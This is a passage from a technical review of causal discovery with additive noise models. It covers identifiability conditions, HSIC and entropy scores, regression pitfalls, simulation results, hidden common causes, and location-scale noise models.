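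Noise with a positive density everywhere always creates such an overlap. Real measurements often have bounded noise, but to resemble the two squares they would also need a flat response within each group and a gap between the groups.

### Three meanings of "invertible"

Part of the confusion is that the word "invertible" refers to different maps in different papers.

So far, invertibility has meant that φ gives different values for different causes, so φ(C) determines C. In an additive noise model, φ may or may not be invertible, and finding the causal direction does not require it to be.

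Invertibility can also refer to the map from noise to effect with the cause held fixed. If this map is invertible, C and E together determine N. *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (2021) calls such models noise injective and notes that additive noise models satisfy the condition, because N = E − φ(C) for any φ. In a post-nonlinear model, N = ψ⁻¹(E) − φ(C), which is why ψ has to be invertible. The model E = CN does not satisfy the condition, because every noise value gives the same effect when C = 0.

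This second property lets us compute the noise from data and test whether it is independent of the supposed cause. Prakash and colleagues mention that some functional models assume the property for this purpose. The property alone does not reveal the direction, because when the joint density is positive everywhere, the percentile construction for unrestricted models fits the distribution in both directions and has the property in both.

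The third map takes the distribution of the cause to the distribution of the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues call P(E|C) injective if different cause distributions always give different effect distributions. One needs injectivity when the distribution of the cause has changed and only new effects are available. With additive noise, injectivity requires φ to be invertible. If φ(c) = c², for example, causes at 2 and at −2 give the same distribution of effects. One must also be able to recover the distribution of φ(C) from the distribution of φ(C) plus noise, as *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) explains.

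Three functions show that identifying the direction and recovering a changed cause distribution are separate problems. In each row, C and N are Gaussian in the training data, and the last column assumes that we already know the direction and the mechanism:

| φ(c) | Direction identifiable? | Changed P(C) recoverable from effects alone? |
|---|---|---|
| c | no | yes |
| c² | yes | no |
| c + c³ | yes | yes |

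### Discrete variables

The theorem relies on derivatives, so it says nothing about variables that take only separate values, such as counts. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, study this case for integers. If the cause or the effect has finitely many possible values, they can state exactly when a model E = φ(C) + N is reversible. The possible values of C must split into groups that meet these conditions:

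- The groups are shifted copies of one another, and the relative probabilities within each group are the same.
- φ is constant on each group.
- The effects that one group can produce do not overlap with those of any other group.

One of their simulations is a discrete counterpart of the two squares. The cause C takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.45. The function is 1 at −3 and 1, and 2 at −1 and 3. The noise is −2, 0 or 2, so the effect is always odd when C is −3 or 1 and always even when C is −1 or 3. Within each pair of causes, the probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 3. Given an odd effect, C is therefore −3 or 1 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and given an even effect, it is −1 or 3 with the same probabilities. These two distributions differ only by a shift of 2, so there is also an additive noise model in the backward direction.

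Each group may also contain just one value. If φ(c) = 10c and the noise is a whole number from 0 to 9, the effect determines the cause, and the backward model has no noise. So when the variables take finitely many values, the function in a reversible model can be either invertible or non-invertible, and the rule for continuous variables does not apply.

Peters and colleagues also generated 1000 random integer models and drew 1000 points from each. Their method found the right direction in 89.9% of cases and never chose the wrong one. It accepted both directions in 5.3% of cases, and in all of these either φ was constant or the effects of different causes did not overlap. It rejected both in the remaining 4.8%, about the rate expected from tests at the 5% level.

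Some discrete variables, such as months or wind directions, are cyclic, so addition wraps around after m values. Peters and colleagues conjectured that a cyclic model is never reversible if φ is not constant and the cause, noise and effect are each neither constant nor uniform. They proved only that reversibility imposes extra constraints on the probabilities.

Suzuki, Inazumi and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of an Integer Modular Acyclic Additive Noise Model*, later found the exact conditions under which the model is reversible when φ is invertible and m is a prime or a power of a prime. If m is prime, as for the seven days of the week, the model is reversible only if the cause is uniform, the noise is uniform or the noise is constant. A uniform cause is plausible for weekdays, because a data set with one record per day contains every weekday equally often.

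For m = 4, their conditions include a counterexample to the conjecture. Let C be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, let N be 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, and let E = C + N, wrapping around after 3. Then E is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so none of the three variables is uniform. Yet C = E + M, again wrapping around, where M is 3 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3 at every value of E. The direction stays hidden because the noise always switches odd values to even and even values to odd, and the cause is uniform within the odd values and within the even values.

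## Fitting the mechanism and testing the direction on a sample

The identifiability results assume that we know the joint distribution exactly. With a sample, we have to estimate the function and then judge whether the estimated residuals are independent of the predictor. Call the measured variables X and Y, since we don't yet know which is the cause. Mooij and colleagues give this general procedure:

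1. On training data, regress Y on X and X on Y. This gives estimates f and g of the two conditional means.
2. On test data, which may be the same points or different ones, compute the residuals Y − f(X) and X − g(Y).
3. Measure how strongly Y − f(X) depends on X, and how strongly X − g(Y) depends on Y.
4. Infer that X causes Y if the first dependence is weaker, and that Y causes X if the second is weaker.

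In principle, the procedure works with any consistent regression method and any consistent measure of dependence. It assumes that an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction, but unless there is a tie, it returns a direction even when neither model fits.

Hoyer and colleagues originally proposed something more cautious. They first test whether X and Y are dependent at all, and stop if they are not. Otherwise they test the residuals in each direction against a fixed significance level, which leaves four possible outcomes:

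- Only the model from X to Y passes, and we tentatively infer that X is the cause.
- Only the model from Y to X passes, and we infer the opposite.
- Both pass, so the data do not settle the direction. Linear Gaussian data should end up here, and so will many small samples.
- Neither passes, so the data come from something other than an additive noise model.

When the test rejects both directions, some users still choose the one with the higher p-value. Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026), in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression*, point out that a double rejection is better evidence of a hidden common cause or a wrong model. A pass means only that the test found no dependence, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a very large sample, even the correct direction may fail the test because the noise is not perfectly additive.

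For more than two variables, Hoyer and colleagues tested every possible graph, which is feasible for about seven variables at most. A faster method regresses each variable on all the others and finds the one whose residual depends on them least. That variable comes last in the causal order. The method removes it, repeats the search among the rest, and finally deletes the arrows that aren't needed to keep the residuals independent. The number of regressions grows only with the square of the number of variables.

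### Measuring dependence with kernels

The usual measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. It compares pairs of data points to test whether those with similar predictor values also tend to have similar residuals.

Let the sample contain n points with predictor values uᵢ and residuals rᵢ. A kernel assigns a similarity to each pair, for example

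Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)²/σ²)

Lᵢⱼ = exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)²/τ²)

The widths σ and τ set how close two values must be to count as similar, and a common choice is the median distance between points. Let J be the n × n matrix with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. The estimate is

HSIC = tr(KJLJ)/n²

Here tr denotes the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying K or L by J on both sides subtracts its row and column averages. HSIC is then the average, over all pairs of points, of the centred similarity in u times the centred similarity in r.

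HSIC can detect dependence that correlation misses, as an example with four points shows. Let u be 0, 0, 1, 1, and use a crude kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. If the residuals are −1, 1, −1, 1, they have the same distribution at both values of u, and HSIC is 0. If they are −1, 1, 0, 0, their correlation with u is still zero, but their spread depends on u, and HSIC is 3/16.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. The estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n, so a small positive value may be due to chance. A permutation test checks this by shuffling the residuals many times and counting how often the shuffled data give an HSIC at least as large as the original data. Hoyer and colleagues instead approximated the distribution of HSIC under independence by a gamma distribution.

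### Comparing entropies instead

A second kind of score never measures dependence directly. The differential entropy H(X) of a variable with density p is the average of −log p(X), and it is larger for more spread-out distributions. The mutual information

I(X; R) = H(X) + H(R) − H(X, R)

is zero if X and R are independent and positive otherwise.

Going from the pair (C, E) to the pair (C, E − f(C)) slides each vertical slice of the scatter plot up or down without stretching it. The joint entropy therefore stays the same, whatever f is, and

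H(C) + H(E − f(C)) = H(C, E) + I(C; E − f(C))

The same argument in the other direction gives

H(E) + H(C − g(E)) = H(C, E) + I(E; C − g(E))

The joint entropy is the same in both lines. If an identifiable model runs from C to E, then f = φ makes the first mutual information zero, but no g makes the second zero. The causal direction therefore has the smaller sum of entropies.

For the earlier example with C and N uniform on [−1, 1], the forward entropies sum to 2 log 2, or about 1.39. In the backward direction, E and the residual C − E/2 both have triangular densities, with entropies 1/2 + log 2 and 1/2, which sum to about 1.69. The difference, about 0.31, is the mutual information between E and the backward residual.

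Estimating the entropies of single variables takes less computation than estimating the dependence between two. But Mooij and colleagues warn that entropy estimators can be very sensitive to rounding. Many of them use the logarithm of the gap between neighbouring values, which is zero when rounding makes values repeat. Comparing the entropy sums also ranks the two directions without showing whether either model fits.

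If C and N are Gaussian, one can replace each entropy by half the logarithm of the corresponding variance. For linear models, this shortcut can't distinguish the two directions, even when the noise is non-Gaussian and the direction is identifiable, because the product of the variances of C and N always equals the product of the variances of E and the backward residual.

### Errors in the fitted function

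Suppose that C really causes E through an additive noise model. The residual that we compute is not N but

E − f(C) = N + (φ(C) − f(C))

The error in brackets is a function of C, so the residual depends on C even though N does not. For example, if f is not flexible enough to fit a bend in φ, the residuals near the bend will be mostly positive or mostly negative. An independence test at its standard threshold may then reject the true model. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theoretical result on how to choose a safe threshold, so they compared the two directions instead.

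A regression that is too flexible causes the opposite problem. If it passes through every data point in both directions, all the residuals are zero and both models appear to fit perfectly. Hoyer and colleagues warn that overfitting can lead one to accept models that should be rejected.

Fitting the regression on one part of the sample and computing the residuals on the other prevents the second problem, because the function can't adapt to noise in points that weren't used to fit it. The first problem remains, since the residuals still contain the error φ(C) − f(C). Splitting also leaves fewer points for each step. In the simulations of *Consistency of Causal Inference under the Additive Noise Model* (2013), inferences from unsplit data varied a lot when the regression method was too flexible, while those from split data remained stable.

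For large samples, Mooij and colleagues prove that the comparison of HSIC values works. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The joint distribution satisfies an additive noise model in one direction and not in the other.
- The kernel is fixed, bounded, non-negative and smooth enough, and it can detect every kind of dependence. A Gaussian kernel qualifies.
- In both directions, the expected mean squared difference between the estimated and the true regression function, at the test points, goes to zero as the sample grows.

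The probability of choosing the right direction then tends to one, with or without splitting. The hard part of the proof is showing that the dependence added by the regression error has a vanishing effect on HSIC. The forward HSIC therefore goes to zero, while the backward HSIC approaches a positive number.

The theorem gives no sample size at which the answer becomes reliable, and it doesn't apply if the noise is only roughly additive. Splitting the data makes the third assumption easier to meet, because many standard regression methods then satisfy it automatically. The 2013 paper proves similar results for entropy scores. The proof for split data needs only that the probability of extreme noise falls off like a power of its size, while the proof for unsplit data needs exponentially decreasing tails and carefully chosen kernel widths.

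### Choosing the function that leaves least dependence

Least squares is the natural choice for Gaussian noise, yet non-Gaussian noise is often what makes the direction identifiable. Mooij, Janzing and colleagues (2009), in *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference*, therefore proposed to choose the function that makes the residuals as independent of the predictor as possible. They write f as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the data points, with a vector of weights α, and minimise

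HSIC(X, Y − f(X)) + (λ/2)‖α‖²

The second term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. Adding a constant to every residual doesn't change HSIC, so the constant is set afterwards so that the residuals average zero.

They tried this on 300 points from E = C² + N, with C uniform on [−1, 1], and tested the residuals in the true direction:

| Noise | HSIC regression | Least squares | Gaussian process |
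|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | p = 0.96 | p = 0.66 | p = 0.87 |
| Exponential | p = 0.55 | p = 0.0010 | p = 0.0028 |

With exponential noise, both standard methods led the independence test to reject the true model at the 1% level. HSIC regression produced residuals that looked more independent than the real noise, which had a p-value of 0.24. This is a concern because a method that can remove chance dependence may also remove some of the real dependence when fitted in the wrong causal direction.

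Papers disagree on how much the choice of regression matters. *Least-Squares Independence Regression for Non-Linear Causal Inference under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2011) also argues that Gaussian process regression may not suit non-Gaussian noise. Hoyer and colleagues, who used it, admit the inconsistency but found that two other regression methods gave much the same results. They expect trouble mainly from outliers. The two positions are compatible if one only compares the p-values of the two directions, because a poor fit lowers both. On real pairs, the 2009 paper found that the standard methods mostly led to similar decisions, but with much lower p-values. A poor fit is more of a problem when each p-value is compared with a fixed threshold.

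Minimising HSIC is also computationally difficult. In their later paper, Mooij and colleagues note that the objective has many local minima, that the result depends strongly on the kernel widths, and that consistency might be hard to prove. They left the method out of their evaluation.

### How much curvature and noise the method needs

Hoyer and colleagues simulated E = C + bC³ + N with Gaussian C and N and tested the residuals at a 2% significance level. Near b = 0, both models passed the tests, so the method mostly left the direction undecided rather than choosing the wrong one. In a second experiment, they kept b = 0 and raised the absolute values of the Gaussian variables to a power q between 0.5 and 2, keeping the signs. The method could identify the direction once q was far enough from 1, the Gaussian case.

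These experiments do not show how much noise the method can tolerate. Kap, Aleksandrova and Engel (2021), in *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*, varied the scale of the noise from 1% to 10,000% of the cause's scale. They simulated E = C + N and E = C³ + N with C and N each Gaussian, uniform or Laplace, giving 18 models. For each model and each of 199 noise levels, they drew 1000 points, ran the comparison with 12 scores, and repeated this 100 times. They used 80% of the points for the regression and the rest for the scores. Kap (2021), in *The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*, a longer account of the work, adds runs without this split and runs with 5% significance tests.

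The table gives the lowest and highest noise levels, as multiples of the cause's level, at which HSIC found the correct direction in about 90% of runs. For the significance tests, a run counts as correct only if the true direction passes and the reverse fails. The highest noise level tried was 100 times the cause's level.

| Function | Cause and noise | Comparison, split | Comparison, unsplit | 5% tests, split | 5% tests, unsplit |
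|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Gaussian | never | never | never | never |
| C | uniform | 0.18–6 | 0.06–16 | 0.38–3 | 0.16–6 |
| C | Laplace | 0.30–5 | 0.10–13 | 0.57–2 | 0.23–4 |
| C³ | Gaussian | 0.09–68 | 0.04–100 | 0.21–37 | 0.09–74 |
| C³ | uniform | 0.05–6 | 0.03–16 | 0.14–4 | 0.05–7 |
| C³ | Laplace | 0.05–100 | 0.02–100 | 0.13–100 | 0.05–100 |

Linear models lose the direction at both ends. To see why, let C have variance 1 and N have standard deviation s. The residual of the best linear backward model is

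M = (s²C − N)/(1 + s²)

At s = 0.1, C accounts for 99% of the variance of E but only 1% of the variance of M. At s = 10 the shares are reversed. In both cases E and M come almost entirely from different independent sources, so they are nearly independent and the wrong model appears correct. Kap and colleagues conclude that accuracy for linear models usually drops below 90% when the noise is less than half or more than five times the level of the cause.

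The upper limits for the cubic models look too high. With Gaussian variables and noise at 68 times the level of the cause, C³ accounts for about 0.3% of the variance of E. With 200 test points, one could hardly detect that the two variables are related, let alone tell which is the cause. Kap and colleagues fitted the cubic models by linear regression on transformed coordinates, which may have made the backward fit worse. The lower limits are easier to believe, since curvature helps when there is little noise.

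Kap advises against splitting the data for linear models unless computing time is short. However, the comparison puts splitting at a slight disadvantage, because the split runs tested independence on 200 points and the unsplit runs on all 1000. Linear regression also has too few parameters to overfit much, so for flexible regression, the instability that the 2013 paper found in unsplit data is a better guide.

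Kap also shifted the means of the variables by up to 100 in either direction, with noise at the level of the cause. This made no difference to the linear models, but the cubic ones became unidentifiable in practice whenever the mean of C was not zero. Around C = 10, C³ is close to a straight line over the range of the data, and its slope is 300, so the noise is tiny by comparison. Whether a mechanism is curved enough to identify the direction therefore depends on the values of the cause as well as on the formula.

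### Recent estimators

The regress-and-test procedure is still in use, but some recent methods replace one of its parts. LOSCAR, a method by Klippert and colleagues, replaces the regression with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a large collection of tabular prediction tasks. TabPFN takes the sample as input and predicts the conditional mean and quantiles of one variable given the other, without further training.

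LOSCAR also allows the location-scale model E = φ(C) + s(C)N. In that model, the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles of E at C = c is s(c) times a constant. Dividing the residual by this distance removes the effect of s, and HSIC can then test whether the result is independent of C. LOSCAR's average accuracy over 19 two-variable benchmarks was 90.04%. A variant with spline regression had trouble with complicated functions, but Klippert and colleagues claim consistency only for this variant, given suitable basis functions. The pretrained network's predictions and the residuals come from the same points, so the conditions for unsplit data matter here.

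Huang and Zhou (2025), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach*, replace the independence test with a comparison of the data's likelihood under the two directions. They object that the computation required for kernel tests grows with the square of the sample size and that the results depend heavily on the kernel. Their algorithm first finds the Markov equivalence class of a larger graph, then uses the likelihood comparison to orient the remaining edges one at a time. This is faster and always produces a decision, but like the entropy score, it cannot reject both directions.

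In *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes*, Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela (2025) use description length instead of independence to find the causal direction. Their method, LCUBE, rescales both variables to between 0 and 1, fits a cubic spline in each direction, and chooses the direction with the shorter total description of the spline and its errors. It has one hyperparameter and is very fast.

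A simple case with a uniform cause, an increasing φ from 0 to 1 and very little noise shows why this can work. A small error N in the effect corresponds to an error of about N/φ′(C) in the cause. Because the slope φ′ averages 1, the average of 1/(φ′)² is at least 1, with equality only for a straight line. For φ(c) = (c + c²)/2 this average is 4/3, so the backward fit has a mean squared error one third larger. Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela prove their result in the limit of vanishing noise and assume that the backward function needs at least as many parameters as the forward one. LCUBE is thus designed for data with little noise, where the backward residuals of a nearly linear model are hardest to tell from independent ones.

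## From a one-way fit to a claim about causes

Suppose an additive noise model fits from X to Y and none fits from Y to X. The identifiability theorems alone don't show that X causes Y. They show that if the true mechanism has additive noise, an additive noise model will almost never fit in the opposite direction. But Y might cause X through a mechanism without additive noise, and the joint distribution might just happen to fit an additive noise model from X to Y. Such a mechanism always exists, because an unrestricted model can generate any joint distribution in either direction.

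The inference therefore needs more than a theorem about additive noise. Written out, the argument is:

1. Either X causes Y or Y causes X, and nothing else links them.
2. An additive noise model fits from X to Y but not from Y to X.
3. If Y caused X, this fit would require a special match between the distribution of Y and the mechanism P(X|Y).
4. Such a match is unlikely, so X probably causes Y.

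### The match that a reversed mechanism would need

Let X and N again be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], with Y = X + N. If Y were the cause, the mechanism would have to draw X, given Y = y, uniformly from an interval of width 2 − |y|. The joint density, which is p(y) divided by this width, is constant only because p(y) happens to be proportional to the width.

If Y were uniform on [−2, 2] and the mechanism stayed the same, the distribution of Y would be symmetric given X = 0 but skewed given X = 0.5, so no additive noise model would fit from X to Y. With this mechanism, the only positive densities on [−2, 2] that allow such a model are proportional to (2 − |y|)exp(ay) for some number a.

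Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, derive a similar constraint for smooth, positive densities. If Y = f(X) + N, the log joint density has second derivative ν″ in y and mixed derivative −ν″f′, where ν is the log density of the noise. Splitting the joint density into p(y) and p(x|y) then gives

(log p(y))″ = −∂²log p(x|y)/∂y² − (1/f′(x)) ∂²log p(x|y)/∂x∂y

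At any fixed value x₀ where f′ is not zero, the right-hand side depends only on the mechanism P(X|Y) and the number f′(x₀). Integrating twice gives log p(y) up to a term ay + b, and b follows because the density integrates to one. So the mechanism, together with x₀, f′(x₀) and a, determines the whole distribution of Y. If Y were the cause, we would expect its distribution and the mechanism to come from separate processes, with no reason for one to determine the other.

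Janzing and Steudel measure this coincidence with algorithmic information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints s. The information that s and t share is

I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t)

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. If two companies sell T-shirts with the same elaborate pattern, we suspect that one copied the other or that both copied a third. Janzing and Steudel apply the same reasoning to the source that produces the cause and the machine that turns it into the effect. If the two arose independently, their descriptions should share almost nothing. But if an additive noise model fits from X to Y, then

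I(P(Y) : P(X|Y)) ≥ K(P(Y)) − K(x₀, f′(x₀)) − K(y₀, a)

again up to a constant, where a is now the slope of log p(y) at some point y₀. If the distribution of Y takes 1000 bits to describe and the subtracted terms come to 40 bits, the mechanism already contains about 960 of those 1000 bits.

The bound is uninformative when the distribution of Y is simple. A Gaussian distribution, for example, takes only two numbers to describe, and the subtracted terms cancel that information. Janzing and Steudel therefore consider the inference more reliable when the distribution of Y is complex.

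The bound is also hard to apply to data. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and real data fit an additive noise model only approximately. For variables with m values, where m is prime and addition wraps around, Janzing and Steudel prove a version that tolerates very slight dependence between X and the residual. With seven values, joint probabilities of at least 0.01 and a precision of 2⁻¹⁰ for the distribution of Y, the mutual information between X and the residual must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. No real sample could establish that, so the result supports the general principle but cannot certify any particular data set.

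Another difficulty is deciding which matches count as unlikely. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables*, draw P(cause) and P(effect|cause) independently from a flat prior over all probability tables, and calculate which direction is more probable. For two binary variables, the odds that X is the cause are

P(Y=0)P(Y=1) / (P(X=0)P(X=1))

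If X equals 1 in 10% of cases and Y equals 1 in 40%, the odds are 0.24/0.09, or about 2.7 to 1. The best rule under this prior is still wrong about 40% of the time for binary variables, but less than 0.1% of the time when each variable has ten values.

These error rates depend on the prior. Chalupka and colleagues note that a different prior can make the same rule wrong every time, even when cause and mechanism are still independent. In their simulations with many irregular priors, the average error rose only slightly, so the rule seems to fail this badly only under an unusual prior. Still, independence of cause and mechanism does not determine the direction unless we also assume something about which distributions are typical.

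### A hidden common cause with an exact copy

Let Z be the outdoor temperature, X the reading of a perfect thermometer, and Y the gas that a town burns for heating. Then X = Z, and

Y = f(Z) + N = f(X) + N

Suppose X is a thermometer reading and Y is a town's gas consumption. With a suitably curved f, an additive noise model fits perfectly from X to Y but not at all from Y to X. Yet heating the thermometer with a match would not reduce the town's gas consumption, so it would be wrong to conclude that X causes Y. More data would not expose this mistake, because the fit is exact.

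The argument about matching distributions does not help here, because P(X), the distribution of outdoor temperature, can be completely independent of P(Y|X), which describes how people heat their homes. The mistake is assuming that nothing else links X and Y. *Leveraging directed causal discovery to detect latent common causes* (Gilligan-Lee, Hart and colleagues, 2019) shows that this problem is general. For every model in which A causes B, there is an observationally equivalent one in which a hidden variable causes both and A is a copy of that variable.

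Hidden causes of Y alone are harmless if they are independent of the measured causes, because they then form part of the noise (*Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, 2023).

An imperfect copy may give the common cause away. Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, study the model

X = u(T) + N₁

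Y = v(T) + N₂

where the hidden cause T and the two noises are independent. If N₁ = 0 and u is invertible, X determines T and we are back to the thermometer. Otherwise, they conjecture that the joint distribution usually identifies the model, up to a relabelling of T. They prove a partial result for a curved relationship with noise that is small compared with the size of the curve.

The method draws a curve through the scatter plot and assigns each data point a position on it as an estimate of T. It then adjusts the positions until they and the two residuals are independent according to HSIC. If N₁ has a much smaller variance than N₂, the method infers that X causes Y. If the variances are similar, it infers a common cause. No mathematical rule determines how much smaller the variance of N₁ must be to infer that X causes Y.

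In a simulation with 200 points and equal noise in both variables, the method found the common cause, and an independence test rejected a direct model from X to Y with p = 0.0015. In a second simulation, the noise in X had a range about ten times as wide as the noise in Y. A direct model from Y to X then passed the independence test with p = 0.97, although neither variable caused the other. Janzing and colleagues accept the conclusion that Y causes X in such a case, because they see little point in separating a quantity from a nearly exact measurement of it. That is reasonable for describing the data, but it wrongly implies that changing the measurement, for example by heating a thermometer, would change X.

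They also used 150 air pressure readings from two weather stations, where they expected time to act as the common cause. The estimated values of T put the readings in almost exactly the right order.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also start by fitting a curve through the data, then apply an existing direction-finding method to each variable paired with its position T on the curve. If the variables share a common cause, the method should find that T causes both. If A causes B instead, T is practically the same as A, so the method should find no direction between A and T. The test requires low noise, and a variable that exactly copies the common cause will still be mistaken for a cause. *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding* (2026) looks for information in noise whose spread varies. It aims to avoid instrumental variables, which influence the effect only through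 the cause and are hard to validate.

If X causes Y and the two also share a hidden cause, the regress-and-test procedure may still find the right direction. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, ran the procedure on simulated pairs from Mooij and colleagues. The procedure found the right direction for 77% of the ordinary pairs and 82% of the pairs with an added common cause. But one variable caused the other in every pair, so these scores do not show that the procedure can recognise when two variables are linked only by a common cause.

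### Recording the effect on another scale

Suppose that E = φ(C) + N, but the data contain S = exp(E) instead of E. Any intervention on C that changes the distribution of E also changes the distribution of S, so the causal relationship is the same. But the noise is no longer additive, because S = exp(φ(C)) · exp(N).

In the backward direction, by contrast, a model exists on the new scale exactly when one existed on the old scale. S and E contain the same information, so C = g(E) + M becomes C = g(log S) + M with the same M.

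If the direction was identifiable before the change, usually neither model fits afterwards, and a cautious user gets no answer. If both models fitted before, the result is worse. In the linear Gaussian example E = C + N with unit variances, the backward model C = E/2 + M becomes

C = (log S)/2 + M

with M still independent of S. An additive noise model now fits perfectly from S to C and not from C to S, so the argument leads to the conclusion that the effect is the cause.

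If we record exp(C) and leave E alone, the one-way fit runs from exp(C) to E, which is correct. In both cases, the fit runs from the distorted variable to the undistorted one, whichever is the cause. The algorithmic bound gives little support to the wrong conclusion here, because the distribution of C is Gaussian, so two numbers describe it. But an independence test does not measure how simple a distribution is.

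A post-nonlinear model fits the pair C and S in both directions, so it replaces a wrong answer with no answer.

Linear changes of unit, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, keep the noise additive, since aE + b = aφ(C) + b + aN. Ni warns that such changes can break methods based on equal noise variances, because changing the unit of one variable can make equal variances unequal.

### Noise whose spread depends on the cause

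Additivity can also fail on the natural scale. Households with low incomes have little choice about how much they spend on holidays, while rich households may spend a lot or almost nothing. The location-scale model E = φ(C) + s(C)N lets the spread of E vary with C in this way. Unless s is constant, the residual s(C)N depends on C, so no additive noise model fits from cause to effect.

Immer and colleagues tested methods that ignore this on five collections of simulated pairs. In two of the collections, the function is invertible and S-shaped, which makes the direction harder to find. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. RESIT is the regress-and-test procedure for additive noise, and CAM compares Gaussian likelihoods under additive noise. LOCI, their own method, estimates both φ and s, here with a neural network.

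| Method | Additive | Additive, S-shaped | Location-scale | Location-scale, S-shaped | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESIT | 100 | 100 | 61 | 6 | 2 |
| CAM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 86 |
| LOCI, independence test | 100 | 100 | 95 | 89 | 100 |
| LOCI, likelihood | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

RESIT's scores of 6% and 2% mean that it chose the wrong direction almost every time, whereas coin flips would score about 50%. The example with S = exp(E) shows how multiplying the noise by a function of the cause can make the forward model fit badly while the backward model fits well. Immer and colleagues always chose the direction with the larger p-value, so the scores don't measure how often a cautious user would have rejected both models.

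One version of LOCI, like LOSCAR, divides the residual by the estimated spread before testing for independence. The other version compares likelihoods and assumes Gaussian noise. Immer and colleagues recommend the independence test when that assumption is doubtful.

For the direction to be identifiable, there must be no location-scale model from effect to cause. Let L be the log joint density and define G(c, e) = s(c)φ′(c) + s′(c)(e − φ(c)). Every smooth location-scale model from C to E satisfies

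∂²L/∂e² + (s/G) ∂²L/∂c∂e + (s′/G) ∂L/∂e = 0

wherever G is not zero. With constant s, this is the equation that Janzing and Steudel use. If a backward location-scale model also exists, P(C|E) must have the location-scale form as well, and a single distribution of E must satisfy the equation at every value of c. Immer and colleagues conclude that only very special combinations can do this. They assume that all the functions are twice differentiable, that s is positive and that the cause has unbounded range. They knew of no complete list of exceptions like the five classes for the post-nonlinear model, although the exceptions with Gaussian noise in both directions are known. *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2025) restates an extension to many variables, which applies the two-variable condition to conditional distributions, as in the additive case.

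Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Skewness-Based Criterion for Addressing Heteroscedastic Noise in Causal Discovery*, avoid estimating φ and s. They assume that the noise is symmetric around zero. The derivative of L with respect to e is then ν′(N)/s(C), which is as likely to be positive as negative at any given size, so its cube averages zero. The cube of the derivative with respect to c usually does not, so they take the variable whose average is closer to zero to be the effect. They also find that this criterion can still identify the causal direction when there is a hidden common cause, if the direct effect is strong enough.

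The criterion sometimes cannot find a causal direction that the additive noise model identifies. For example, if E = C + C³ + N with standard Gaussian C and N, changing the signs of both C and E leaves the joint density unchanged, so both averages are zero. Lin and colleagues show that such exceptions are rare among all possible models, but symmetric causes and odd functions are common choices in practice.

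### The price of a wider class

Allowing the spread to vary helps when the true mechanism needs it, but it also gives the backward model more freedom. In the uniform example, only the changing width of the backward residual identified the direction. A location-scale model can reproduce it:

C = E/2 + (1 − |E|/2)M

where M is uniform on [−1, 1] and independent of E. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2022), in *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery*, point out that the direction is therefore no longer identifiable. This does not contradict the theorem of Immer and colleagues, because the variables have bounded ranges.

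A one-way fit is also weaker evidence when the model class is wider. In the additive case, the mechanism P(X|Y) and one number, f′(x₀), determine the second derivative of log p(y). In the location-scale case, the corresponding equation needs three numbers, the values of f, f′ and s′/s at x₀. Each extra number makes a match between p(y) and P(X|Y) less of a coincidence. This hardly matters if the distribution takes hundreds of bits to describe, but if it is simple, the extra numbers may remove all the evidence.

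More flexible regression can produce wrong answers if the score assumes the wrong noise. Schultheiss and Bühlmann consider E = βC + N, with C and N uniform on [−1, 1], and compare directions by a Gaussian likelihood. This amounts to comparing the products of variances, which are always equal in the two directions for straight-line fits. Flexible regression doesn't reduce the error in the forward direction, where the true function is a straight line, but it can in the backward direction by following a curve. At β = 3, the backward product is about 7% smaller, so the score selects the wrong direction even with unlimited data. At β = 1, the backward regression is also a straight line and the two directions score equally, but allowing the residual spread to vary makes the wrong direction score better.

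### Broken assumptions in larger graphs

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 algorithms under eight violations of their assumptions, with over 70,000 runs on more than 2400 synthetic data sets. The graphs had 10, 20 or 50 variables, and each setting had ten data sets of 2000 points. The violations included hidden common causes, measurement error, missing data and noise variances that differed between two parts of the sample. Yi and colleagues scored each result by how many arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph, and by how well it predicted interventions.

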